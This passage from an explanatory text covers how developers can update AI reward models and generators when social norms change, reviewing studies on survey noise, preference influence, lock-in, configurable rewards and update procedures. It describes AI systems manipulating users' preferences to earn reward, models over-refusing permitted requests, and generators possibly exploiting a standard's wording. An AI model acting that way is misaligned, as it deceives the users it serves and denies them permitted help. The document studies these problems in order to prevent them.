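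Developers should write down the conditions for a rollback, a return to the previous version, before they see the results. They might roll back if serious reports exceed five per million conversations, if the violation rate for any audited group doubles, or if over-refusal rises by more than two percentage points. They should pause the rollout immediately after a single confirmed breach of an absolute prohibition. Rolling back helps only if the older version behaves better, so developers have to run the same prompt on both versions. If both fail, they have to block the output with a filter instead. A rule allowing developers to pause a release because of expert testers' doubts might have stopped the GPT-4o update.

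## Deciding whether a norm has really changed

A generator can pass every test and still follow an outdated standard, because norms (what people regard as acceptable) can change while the written standard stays the same. Suppose a chatbot's standard permits gentle jokes about stuttering, and a year after release fewer people approve of them. Before changing the reward, the developer has to find out why approval fell, since it can fall for several reasons.

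| Possible cause | Example | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| People reconsidered | They now think the jokes demean people who stutter | Ask the same people again, and ask for their reasons |
| People answered inconsistently | They were tired or undecided | Repeat some questions within each survey |
| Different people answered | More young people joined the survey | Compare people of the same age |
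| The system influenced its users | The chatbot kept telling them that such jokes are cruel | Compare users with similar people who don't use it |

### How often people contradict themselves

Moral judgments can vary within days, as Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They gave eight facts about each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and years of life a transplant would add.

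Participants compared 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to five sessions within two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the layout so people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five.

On average, people shown the same pair repeatedly departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. People who took more facts into account contradicted themselves more often, as did people facing choices they found difficult. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't just random noise, but noise could still explain much of it, because a passing mood can most easily change people's answers when the choice is difficult.

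The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session to look for changes in how people decided. Models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Models based on 60 choices contain a lot of random error, but that error alone wouldn't make agreement fall with time.

The researchers then divided the participants at the median on both measures of stability:

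| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of the person | People | Typical pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more on the facts they considered most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by weighing more facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many facts in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept changing how much each fact mattered |

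AI models were worse at predicting the choices of people who were unstable on both measures than of people who were stable on both. The gap in error rates was 16 percentage points for neural networks trained on one person's choices and 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's. GPT-2 made more errors overall, so its smaller gap is not an advantage. Some of the gap is unavoidable because no model can reliably predict answers that people give inconsistently. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as time passed after training.

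People who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI should follow a considered change of mind but ignore changes caused by fatigue. Since choices alone can't show which happened, the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

The study gives a useful estimate of everyday inconsistency, but it covers two weeks rather than a generation. Its participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and doctors making real choices might be more consistent.

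### Testing a fall in approval

Suppose that 60% of 400 people approve of the jokes in one survey, and 52% of another 400 approve a year later. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times 0.40}{400}+\frac{0.52\times 0.48}{400}}\approx 0.035$$

The fall of 8 percentage points is about 2.3 standard errors. If opinion hadn't changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence for a single question, but a developer who tracks 50 topics should expect about one such false alarm.

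Inconsistent answers could explain part of the fall. If everyone gave their real view in the first survey and a random 10% gave the opposite of theirs in the second, approval would be

$$0.60\times 0.90 + 0.40\times 0.10 = 0.58$$

Random switching would therefore explain two points of the eight-point fall. It would explain all eight only if 40% of respondents switched, twice the highest average rate in the kidney study. If people were equally inconsistent in both surveys, switching would explain none of the fall.

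A change in who answers could explain all of the difference in approval between two surveys. If 80% of long-standing users and 40% of new users approve, overall approval falls from 60% to 52% when long-standing users go from 50% to 30% of the sample, even if nobody changes their mind. The developer can correct for this by weighting both surveys to the same mix of users.

Weighting can also hide a real change. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out that norms can change because younger generations replace older ones. The developer therefore has to check whether the population has changed or only the sample.

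Asking the same 400 people twice avoids this problem and gives a more precise result. Suppose 56 of them switch from approval to disapproval and 24 switch the other way, for a net loss of 32 people, or 8 percentage points. If switches in both directions were equally likely, the standard error of the net loss would be $\sqrt{80}$, or about 8.9 people. The loss is 3.6 standard errors, which is much stronger evidence than two separate samples would provide.

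Both surveys should use the same wording. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that asking about a preference can help create it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. The paper also distinguishes passing wants from goals, personal identity and lasting values. A thumbs-up for a joke may reflect only a passing want, so a change in ratings is weaker evidence that a norm has changed than a change in people's answers about what is acceptable.

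### When a system changes the people who judge it

Even a careful survey can't show whether the system caused the change, because people may sincerely and consistently hold views that it gave them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how a reward can encourage this kind of influence. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health. Alice would end up satisfied with a result she originally wanted to prevent.

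A second example puts numbers on the problem. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. Showing them the first time earns a reward of −100, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so each later time earns +100. If leaving him alone earns nothing, showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps earns a total of

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Influencing Bob yields a higher reward from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change only once. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change.

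They compared eight possible objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change, and found a serious weakness in each:

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | It can gain by changing later preferences |
| Preferences at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Preferences at the start | It can lock people into their old views |
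| Preferences people would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on them |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Only the immediate reaction | It can still use clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose them |
| Every set of preferences a person could come to have | It may be able to do almost nothing |

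Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF for chatbots to satisfying the preferences people have at the end of an interaction, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Regular retraining may not fix this. If a user is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer asks what he wants, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and training on his answer will keep him a conspiracy theorist.

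These examples are hypothetical, and we can't tell from the mathematics which kinds of influence are wrong. The same numbers could describe a teacher who gives a reluctant child books until the child loves reading. Kanwal and Tran note that schools deliberately shape children's values and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. They propose that AI's influence should be free of manipulation and leave people with coherent values they endorse on reflection. A developer could apply this by telling people how the system may have influenced them and asking whether they still endorse their new view.

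### Feedback loops that entrench opinions

A system can entrench opinions even if nothing rewards it for influencing people. A chatbot that learns from users' views and repeats them can make users more confident, and then learn from that confidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this as a mistake in counting evidence, in which users treat the chatbot's answer as an independent opinion although it partly repeats their own.

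In the model, $n$ people and an AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of $\lambda_2$. The group becomes confident in a wrong answer when

$$n\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Moral questions may have no correct answer of this kind, but the same double counting could still make a group more certain than its reasons justify.

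Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own views. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. Since the same small model simulated everyone, this is weak evidence about real groups.

The researchers then analysed real conversations in WildChat, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over about a year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, the effect on that measure was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers call the evidence preliminary. Also, people who discuss fewer topics don't necessarily hold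 fewer opinions.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine whether personal assistants could slow moral change. In their model, an assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user towards it. Meanwhile, experience pulls the user towards values that suit current conditions. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, the user's values lag behind by

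$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

where $\alpha$ is the assistant's influence, $\lambda$ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and $w$ is how quickly the user learns from experience. With the study's default values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the lag is $40v$, twice what it would be without the assistant.

The gap between the user's values and the assistant's estimate of them is $v/\lambda$, or $10v$, regardless of how strongly the assistant influences the user. A user who trusts the assistant because it seems to understand them would therefore get no warning that it is slowing the change in their values. If institutions also adapt to people's current views, society as a whole changes more slowly.

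The delay follows from the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past views, and that assumption may often be false. Tomašev and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. Their model also treats adapting to current conditions as beneficial, although they acknowledge that resisting a social trend can be a moral duty.

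If these models are even partly right, steady approval among daily users doesn't prove that a norm has stayed the same, because the system may be keeping their views from changing. Comparing them with non-users can help. If approval falls by 8 points among users and by 3 among similar people who don't use the system, the system might account for 5 of the 8 points. Randomly assigning people to use it or not would give stronger evidence, because users and non-users may differ in other ways.

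### Learning norms from everyday approval and disapproval

Surveys are run only occasionally and are somewhat artificial. Leibo and colleagues propose that AI systems learn norms as people do, from everyday signs of approval and disapproval, such as compliments, rebukes and bans from online forums. They call these signs sanctions. In their theory, a behaviour counts as a norm if a community has an established pattern of encouraging it or discouraging the alternative.

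A chatbot in an online community would learn from members' reactions to its own messages and to each other's. The researchers think approval and disapproval buttons would miss too much nuance, so they suggest also detecting sanctions from the emotional tone of messages, abandoned conversations, and moderators' records of past bans. Each community would train its own version, so the people giving feedback would be the ones using the system.

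The system would also need to check whether a person is a trustworthy guide to the norm before learning from them. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, had no way to do this, and a coordinated group of users taught it to write offensive messages. As a further safeguard, the system could learn a new norm immediately but wait to act on it until the change had passed stress tests and safety checks.

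Waiting leaves a system applying an outdated norm when the norm really does change fast, as mask-wearing did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some changes also come with little warning. Leibo and colleagues explain that people who dislike a norm may stay silent until they see that objecting has become safer, and then many abandon it at once. A system that learns only from visible reactions would miss their earlier dissatisfaction.

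A surge in online disapproval may also partly reflect what the platform rewards rather than a changed norm. Leibo and colleagues cite a study of a social network in which people who received more likes and shares for disapproving posts wrote more of them on later days. The proposal is theoretical, and it is unclear how well software could distinguish a real rebuke from sarcasm or friendly teasing.

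### Who may declare that a standard has changed

Evidence that opinion has changed doesn't settle who has the authority to change the standard. In practice, the developer usually decides. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision in February 2025, based on outside feedback and the company's own research. OpenAI also said it wanted much broader public input in future.

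OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported that the rankings of chatbot answers OpenAI collected from about 1,000 people had led to further changes. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

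A researcher and a language model separately turned these disagreements into proposed changes. Only the researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical.

The agreement figure may be too high because the language model had already been trained on human preference data. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they wanted. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so someone who wanted to permit erotica may not have considered children's safety.

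The exercise showed where people disagreed with the Model Spec, but a single survey couldn't show whether their views had changed. OpenAI could find out by repeating the survey with the same prompts. Participants could influence revisions, but only OpenAI had the power to approve or block them.

Legislators have a clearer mandate, at least in a democracy, because voters can remove them. Leibo and colleagues, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, explain that legal systems include rules for changing other rules. A legislature can therefore change a law without waiting for everyone's habits to change. For example, it could require a model's constitution to forbid defamation. But explicit rules work better for broad prohibitions than for judgments that depend on context, such as whether a joke is affectionate or cruel.

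For those judgments, people in the affected community often know more than legislators or the developer. Leibo and colleagues argue that developers should involve the relevant communities in decisions about offensive language. They describe how automated filters give high toxicity scores to posts by drag queens who use words such as "bitch" affectionately. A vote among all users could ban a word that a group uses with pride, or permit one that its members find degrading. But members of a community disagree among themselves, and a developer who chooses their representatives can influence the answer.

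### Principles that should not follow opinion

A community has a weaker claim to change rules that protect people outside it. Leibo and colleagues would let communities adapt a shared base model to their own norms but keep its provider responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards. They give the example of an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They don't offer a general rule for when the provider should intervene. OpenAI is also less likely to change higher-authority rules in its Model Spec in response to public input.

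The strongest reason to protect some principles is that a majority can approve of harming a minority. If most users came to think that mocking disabled people was harmless, a reward based on their approval would train the generator to produce such mockery. Even a real change in opinion wouldn't make the mockery acceptable.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, use the abolition of slavery as an example of moral progress and argue that an AI that only tracks current values still tends to reinforce the status quo. They trained language models on texts from nine centuries to test whether AI could anticipate changes in values as well as follow them. But predicting a change doesn't show that it is an improvement, so somebody still has to make that moral judgment.

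Today's principles may contain errors that few people have noticed, which is a reason not to make them permanent. Developers should not change protections for basic rights in response to ratings or opinion polls, but should allow changes through public debate and law, with published reasons. Norms about slang or humour can follow opinion more closely, because mistakes there usually do less damage and are easier to reverse.

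## Updating the reward when standards change

Suppose a developer has good evidence that people no longer accept jokes about stuttering, and has revised the written standard to forbid them. The old reward model still gives such jokes a good score. The work needed to change this depends on whether the standard is stored in labelled examples, in a small set of weights, or in a text included in the reward model's input whenever it scores an output.

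| Method | What the developer edits | What needs retraining | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Preference pairs | The whole reward model | Old labels outvote new ones, or the model forgets other rules |
| Adding rules | Rules and grader prompts | About 20 weights | The grader misreads a rule, or the old score outweighs it |
| Refitting personal weights | The group of people represented | A few weights per person | People care about something that the model can't express |
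| Reading the standard at run time | The text of the standard | Nothing in the reward model | The model falls back on what it learned in training |

### Relabelling and retraining

An ordinary reward model learns the standard only from its preference pairs, so the developer has to find the pairs that a new rule affects, ask people to judge them again, and retrain the model. Relabeling can't fix a pair in which both answers break the new rule. If the rule forbids jokes about stuttering and both answers contain one, either label trains the model to score one forbidden joke above another, so the developer also needs new outputs without the joke.

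Adding new labels while keeping the old ones may not be enough to change how the reward model ranks answers. Suppose 900 old comparisons favour an answer with the joke over a plain one, and 300 new comparisons favour the plain one. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that 75% of people prefer the answer with the joke and scores it 1.10 higher. The developer would need more than 900 new comparisons favouring the plain answer to reverse the ranking, or could remove the old ones.

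Removing all the old data creates the opposite problem, because a model trained only on the new rule can forget the rules that haven't changed. In simulated control tasks from *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), a learner's safety violations spiked when it switched from a faucet task to a button task, although the definition of safety stayed the same. A method designed to preserve earlier learning avoided the spike but seemed to prioritize safety over performance. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes a form of safety training for language models that holds up better when they are later trained on ordinary instructions. The simplest precaution for a reward model is to keep all the old pairs that are still correct under the new standard and mix them with the new ones.

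Relabelling is also slow. Mu and colleagues point out that changing annotators' instructions may force a developer to discard data and collect it again, and that developers often discover a fault only after training the generator. A correction to a grader's prompt applies to every output immediately.

### Adding rules to an outdated reward model

The same team tested whether rules could compensate for a reward model trained on outdated safety data. A generator trained with this reward model alone refused 19.9% of permitted requests. They then added their rule-based reward to the old score and trained again.

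| | Outdated safety data | With rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted requests not refused | 80.1% | 90.8% |
| Outputs without disallowed content | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| Ideal refusals, where the standard requires one | 0% | 75.2% |

After rules were added to the old reward model, over-refusals fell by about 10 percentage points and safety improved slightly. The rules had to outweigh the old model's mistakes. For example, if the old model scores a refusal 1.2 points above a helpful answer to a permitted request, the rules have to favor the helpful answer by 2.2 points, because the fitting target is a lead of at least 1 point for the better answer. Refitting the rules' weights takes only minutes.

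The experiment is weaker evidence about changing standards than it appears. Adding the rules to a reward model trained on current human labels cut over-refusals by even more, about 16 points, so part of the benefit probably comes from correcting excessive caution, whatever its cause. The change in refusal style is more convincing, because the old data had produced no ideal refusals. But the test used the same graders as the reward, which may have inflated the result. The rules also don't correct the old data's other faults, such as a preference for a patronising tone.

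### Refitting a few weights

Sometimes people's priorities change while the things they care about stay the same. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a method for this case. It represents everyone's preferences with a small set of shared scoring functions, called reward bases. Person $n$'s reward for an output is a weighted sum:

$$R_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\,V_k(x,y)$$

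Here $V_k$ is a reward basis and $w_{nk}$ is the weight that person $n$ gives it. The developer learns the bases and the weights together from a large set of comparisons that records who made each one. The bases then stay fixed, so adding a person requires fitting only $K$ weights, and Freedman cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough.

Suppose there are two bases, one for care and one for respect for authority. A father has forbidden his teenager to study art, and a chatbot can answer in two ways. At first, people give care a weight of 0.5 and respect for authority a weight of 0.8. Years later, they give care 0.8 and respect for authority −0.1.

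| Answer | Care | Authority | Score with the old weights | Score with the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept your father's decision | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Tell him what you want and why | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Changing two numbers, without retraining the scoring functions, lowers the share of people predicted to prefer the first answer from 75% to 27% under the Bradley–Terry model.

Now suppose people start to object when a chatbot repeats private facts about someone's relatives. Two answers both score 1 for care and 2 for authority, but one of them mentions the father's medical history. Both answers score $w_1 + 2w_2$ whatever the weights, so the model predicts an even split even if everyone rejects the indiscreet one. If indiscreet answers also tend to score higher on care, fitting to people's objections will push down the weight on care, and the reward model will start to penalise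 care itself. A developer can watch for these problems by checking how well the refitted models predict new participants' comparisons that were held out from the fitting. If accuracy drops, the developer needs a new basis, which requires a larger dataset and retraining rather than refitting.

### Letting a jury choose

Freedman uses the personal reward models as a jury. The generator writes several answers, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. The main proposal is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each juror's next choice. It suits language models because they tend to produce near-duplicates. If 55 of 100 jurors want a serious answer but split 30 to 25 between two almost identical ones, a joke preferred by the other 45 would win on first choices alone. Instant-runoff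 voting eliminates the answer with 25 votes, and the other serious answer wins 55 to 45.

Freedman took six bases (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) from research on moral psychology instead of learning them, and simulated all the annotators using hand-chosen distributions of weights for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Most simulated people from the 16th century, for example, gave authority a weight of around 1.2 and equality around −1.0. The fitted models ranked 86–91% of answer pairs in the same order as the true weights did. Juries from different centuries usually chose different answers, but this follows almost directly from the weights they were given.

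On questions about gender equality and marriage, a jury drawn equally from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries most often elected the 16th-century jury's favourite under instant-runoff voting. Under Borda count, which ordinary preference training roughly follows, it most often elected the 20th-century favourite. The 21st-century favourite won under neither rule. Adding new jurors while keeping the old ones can therefore still let outdated views win, and the voting rule can determine which ones.

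Freedman therefore proposes a sliding window, in which the developer recruits new people each round and keeps only those from the last $\omega$ rounds. The paper proves a limit on how far such a jury can drift from the population. Multiplying all of someone's weights by the same positive number doesn't change how they rank answers, so only the direction of their weights matters. The distance between two groups is the smallest average amount by which members' directions would have to move for one group to match the other. If the population moves by at most $\delta$ per round, then

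$$D \le E + S + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

where $D$ is the distance from the fitted jury to the current population. $E$ is the average error in the directions of jurors' fitted weights. $S$ is the sampling error, the distance between the jurors' true views and those of the populations they came from, averaged over the window. The last term is staleness. People recruited $j$ rounds ago came from a population at most $j\delta$ away from today's, and the average of $0, 1, \dots, \omega-1$ is $(\omega-1)/2$. The proof adds the three distances together, since the direct distance from the jury to the population can't exceed the length of a path through intermediate points.

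With monthly recruitment and a drift of 0.02 per month, staleness adds up to 0.11 for a twelve-month window and 0.02 for a three-month one, on a scale where opposite views are 2 apart. The longer window has four times as many jurors, but with six bases, the expected sampling error shrinks no faster than roughly the fifth root of the number of jurors, so the extra jurors would reduce it by only about a quarter.

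The bound holds only for preferences that the fixed bases can express, so it does not help detect a new concern such as privacy. It limits how much jurors' views can differ, but even a small difference can change the winner of a close vote.

### Reading the standard at run time

A configurable reward model takes the current standard as an input, along with the prompt and the output, which makes new concerns easier to add. For example, a developer can add a clause against revealing relatives' medical histories, and the scores change without retraining. Switching a detector between strict and loose modes is much cruder, because one setting changes how it treats every borderline category at once.

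A reward model trained on a single standard can learn to ignore the standard's text, since the text never changes. Training on counterfactual standards addresses this by pairing the same output with different rules, which can change the correct verdict. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, start with real, labelled conversations. For each one, a language model writes one new category that the answer would violate and one that it would not. The researchers then add or remove categories at random and update the label. For example, an answer that recommends a wine is safe under an ordinary standard, becomes unsafe when a clause forbids alcohol, and stays safe when a clause forbids gambling. The reward model therefore cannot label every case correctly by memorising that wine is acceptable.

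A second kind of change teaches degrees of severity. For a category such as violence, a language model lists types of content from most to least severe and writes clauses that forbid more or fewer of them. The same answer should get a lower safety score under the stricter clause. Generated clauses don't always work as intended, so Jiang and colleagues kept a pair only if they could be 95% confident that the stricter clause caught more than 95% of what the looser one caught. In a manual check of 100 of the remaining pairs, 85% were in the intended order.

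They tested the 8-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks whose standards it had not seen. CoSApien has standards written for organisations such as a games studio and a publisher in the Arab world. DynaBench has many rules that people wrote to be logically demanding. The figures are F1 scores.

| Model | CoSApien | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.0 | 13.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.9 | 38.2 |
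| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no extra training | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Configurable model, without added categories | 81.5 | 69.2 |
| Configurable model, full training | 94.6 | 75.8 |

Guard models built around a fixed list of harms do badly on DynaBench. Leaving out the counterfactual categories lowers the score on CoSApien by 13 points. On DynaBench, though, the finished model scores only 2.4 points higher than the general-purpose model it was built from, which had no safety training beyond what its maker gave it.

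In another test, the model flagged 84.3% of answers that violated exactly one category of the standard. Deleting that category lowered the rate by only 12.5 percentage points, so the model still flagged most of these answers even though no remaining rule forbade them. Replacing the category with an explicit permission lowered the rate by 70.8 points. A developer who relaxes a rule should therefore state what is now allowed, because otherwise the model applies norms it learned in training.

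A standard can also be too long for the model. Some in DynaBench were, so the researchers used a search tool to pick the 20 most relevant categories for each conversation. A clause that the search misses can't affect the score.

### Detectors that read rules for agents

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies counterfactual training to detectors that judge the actions of AI agents. Some training examples keep the agent's actions fixed and change a permission, threshold or exception in the rules. Others keep the rules fixed and change what happened, such as whether the agent had authorisation or refused a request instead of carrying it out. The researchers also reorder and renumber the rules, so the detector can't learn that "rule 7" always means privacy. *RePolicy* (2026) describes a similar precaution, in which a detector has to pick the applicable policy from a changing library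 that contains decoys.

AdaGuard takes up to 100 rules as input and lists the ones the agent broke. The table compares its accuracy with that of DynaGuard, an earlier detector from the team behind DynaBench.

| Detector | AdaGuard's own test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard 4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |

Each detector outperforms the other on the test from its own developers. This suggests that either may perform poorly on an entirely new standard, and Feng and colleagues say that their results don't establish that AdaGuard transfers to new settings without further training. On its developers' test, the 8-billion-parameter version of AdaGuard found the exact set of broken rules in 77.1% of cases and missed about 18% of the violating examples altogether. Naming the broken rule is still useful in a reward, because a developer can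 check whether the new clause caused a change in scores.

Reading the rules also seems to reduce forgetting. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes BabelGuard-7B, a multilingual detector trained in two stages, with new rules in the second. After training, its F1 score on simple prompts was 0.97 for both old and new rules. The two scores were also close on chatbot responses, at 0.66 and 0.67, but the detector missed about half of all violations there.

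### Getting the change into the generator

Changing the reward does not change the parameters of a generator that has already been trained. The generator will keep producing jokes about stuttering until the developer retrains it or uses the new reward to choose among its outputs.

Best-of-n selection with the new reward is quicker than retraining the generative model. A jury of personal reward models also selects among candidates, so it can reflect new weights on the day the developer fits them. But selection fails whenever all the candidates break the rule.

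Retraining changes the generator itself, but the KL penalty can limit that change. Suppose the new reward scores the plain answer 2 points above the joke, and beta, the strength of the penalty, is 0.5. If the reference model is the old trained generator, which produced the joke 98% of the time, the best new generator still produces it 47% of the time. If the reference is an earlier version that produced the joke 30% of the time, the new generator produces it only 0.8% of the time. Restarting from a version that never learned the old standard can therefore make an update far more effective. Methods such as R2M, which adjust the reward model during training, don't solve this problem because they track changes in the generator and receive no information about a new standard.

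Jiang and colleagues retrained Mistral 7B, an open model, on standards held out of the reward model's training. The reward was a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. The table compares generators trained with their configurable reward model to generators trained with ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was given the same standards.

| Standard | Llama reward: safety | Llama reward: helpfulness | Configurable reward: safety | Configurable reward: helpfulness |
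|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab publisher | 0.92 | 3.80 | 0.77 | 4.75 |
| Film production | 0.87 | 3.49 | 0.81 | 4.93 |
| Game development | 0.87 | 3.59 | 0.80 | 4.72 |
| Language learning | 0.93 | 3.04 | 0.83 | 4.71 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.94 | 4.12 | 0.85 | 4.89 |

The configurable reward gives the better combined score for all five standards, but each of its generators is less safe and more helpful than its counterpart. The researchers attribute this to less over-refusal, and they may be right. A publisher that cares most about never offending its readers would still prefer the safer generator. The researchers also did not study whether generators learn to exploit the wording of a standard, for instance by satisfying a clause literally while defeating its purpose.

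### A generator that reads the standard itself

A developer can avoid retraining for each change if the generator takes the standard as input. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained generators to follow a description of allowed and forbidden content placed before the conversation. They paired each training prompt with four standards, including one that allowed none of the risks in the prompt and one that allowed all of them and more. A language model identified which risks each answer contained. An answer got a large penalty for containing a forbidden risk, a medium one for failing to address the request, and a small one for containing an allowed risk. They used these penalties to build 122,000 preference pairs for direct preference optimisation.

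One test standard, for the Arab publisher, forbids alcoholic drinks. When asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, the trained generator wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea, which is more useful than most of the fixed refusals an ordinary chatbot gives.

The next table compares the trained generator with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, given only the standard and five examples in its prompt. The unseen standards cover weapons, drugs and sexual content, which were held out of the training categories.

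| | Helpful and within the standard | Helpful but against the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, familiar standards | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Prompting only, unseen standards | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Trained, familiar standards | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Trained, unseen standards | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training roughly doubled the share of helpful answers that complied with the standards, even on unseen standards. It also more than doubled the share of helpful answers that violated them. A single score combines both figures, with helpful compliant answers counted positively, helpful violations negatively and refusals as zero. The trained generator scores much higher on this measure, 0.293 to 0.141 on unseen standards. A developer who considers a violation several times worse than a refusal might not consider the trained generator better.

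Requests that a standard only partly allows were especially hard. The games studio's standard permits some violence, and one test prompt asks for both a duel with wooden swords and a sex scene. The generator has to write the duel and leave out the sex scene. Test sets for an updated standard need such mixed requests, because a generator can handle fully allowed and fully forbidden ones correctly with a single yes-or-no decision.

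This flexibility creates a security problem because anyone who can edit the text can authorise harmful content. Zhang and colleagues recommend that only authorised people, such as a client company's safety staff, propose a standard, and that the model's provider review it before use. Ordinary users would get a version with the approved text already in place.

### Anticipating the next change

All these methods respond to a change that has already happened, and the survey, revision and retraining may take many months. A developer who could predict how norms would change might prepare earlier. Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym to study this idea, using texts from 1221 to 2022. They trained two language models on each century's texts, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, and used these 18 models as stand-ins for people of the past. A questionnaire of 5,104 items measures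 each model's values on 19 dimensions.

The framework sets three tasks. In the first, an AI system has to keep up with values as they change over the centuries. In the second, it scores better if its values resemble those of later centuries. The third also lets the AI influence values, by training the stand-in for each period on the AI's outputs, and compares the resulting history with the real one.

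The simplest approach to all three is to retrain on each century's preferences as they arrive. The alternative is to extrapolate. If approval of a joke falls from 60% to 52%, straight-line extrapolation predicts 44% next time, and the developer would train on that figure now. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, straight-line extrapolation was never the best method, though more complex extrapolation sometimes was. But with direct preference optimisation, following current values beat both kinds of extrapolation even on the prediction task, scoring 31.7 against 31.3 and 30.1. The researchers call these results exploratory. Nearly all the texts are in English, and the stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent.

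Even an accurate forecast wouldn't show that the change was an improvement, since tolerance of a minority has sometimes declined for long periods. An AI trained on an extrapolation of such a trend would treat that minority worse than the public currently wanted, and it might help bring about the predicted opinions. Freedman chose the more modest goal of adapting after values change, which requires no assumption about the direction of change. Forecasts can still be useful for drafting a clause or collecting test cases early, as long as the reward stays tied to the standard that people have approved.

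### A procedure for updates

An update can fail by changing too little or too much, so a developer needs to test for both. The developer first assigns a single version number to the text of the standard, the grader prompts, the reward model and its weights, and the generator trained on them. Changing one clause per version makes it much easier to find the cause of an unexpected result.

Before retraining anything, the developer collects two sets of cases. The first contains outputs whose verdict must change, in varied wording and in every language that the product supports. The second contains outputs whose verdict must stay the same, particularly those that resemble the first set. For the rule about stuttering, the cases might include these:

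| Output | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A gentle joke about someone's stutter | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A list of insults for a classmate who stutters | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A joke about stuttering, quoted in advice on bullying | Allowed | Allowed |
| Help for a comedian who stutters with their own act | Allowed | Allowed |
| A gentle joke about a politician's speech | Allowed | Allowed |

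People in the affected community should help write these cases. Whether the new rule covers the fourth case is a real choice, and a developer who assumes it does might silence the people the rule was meant to protect.

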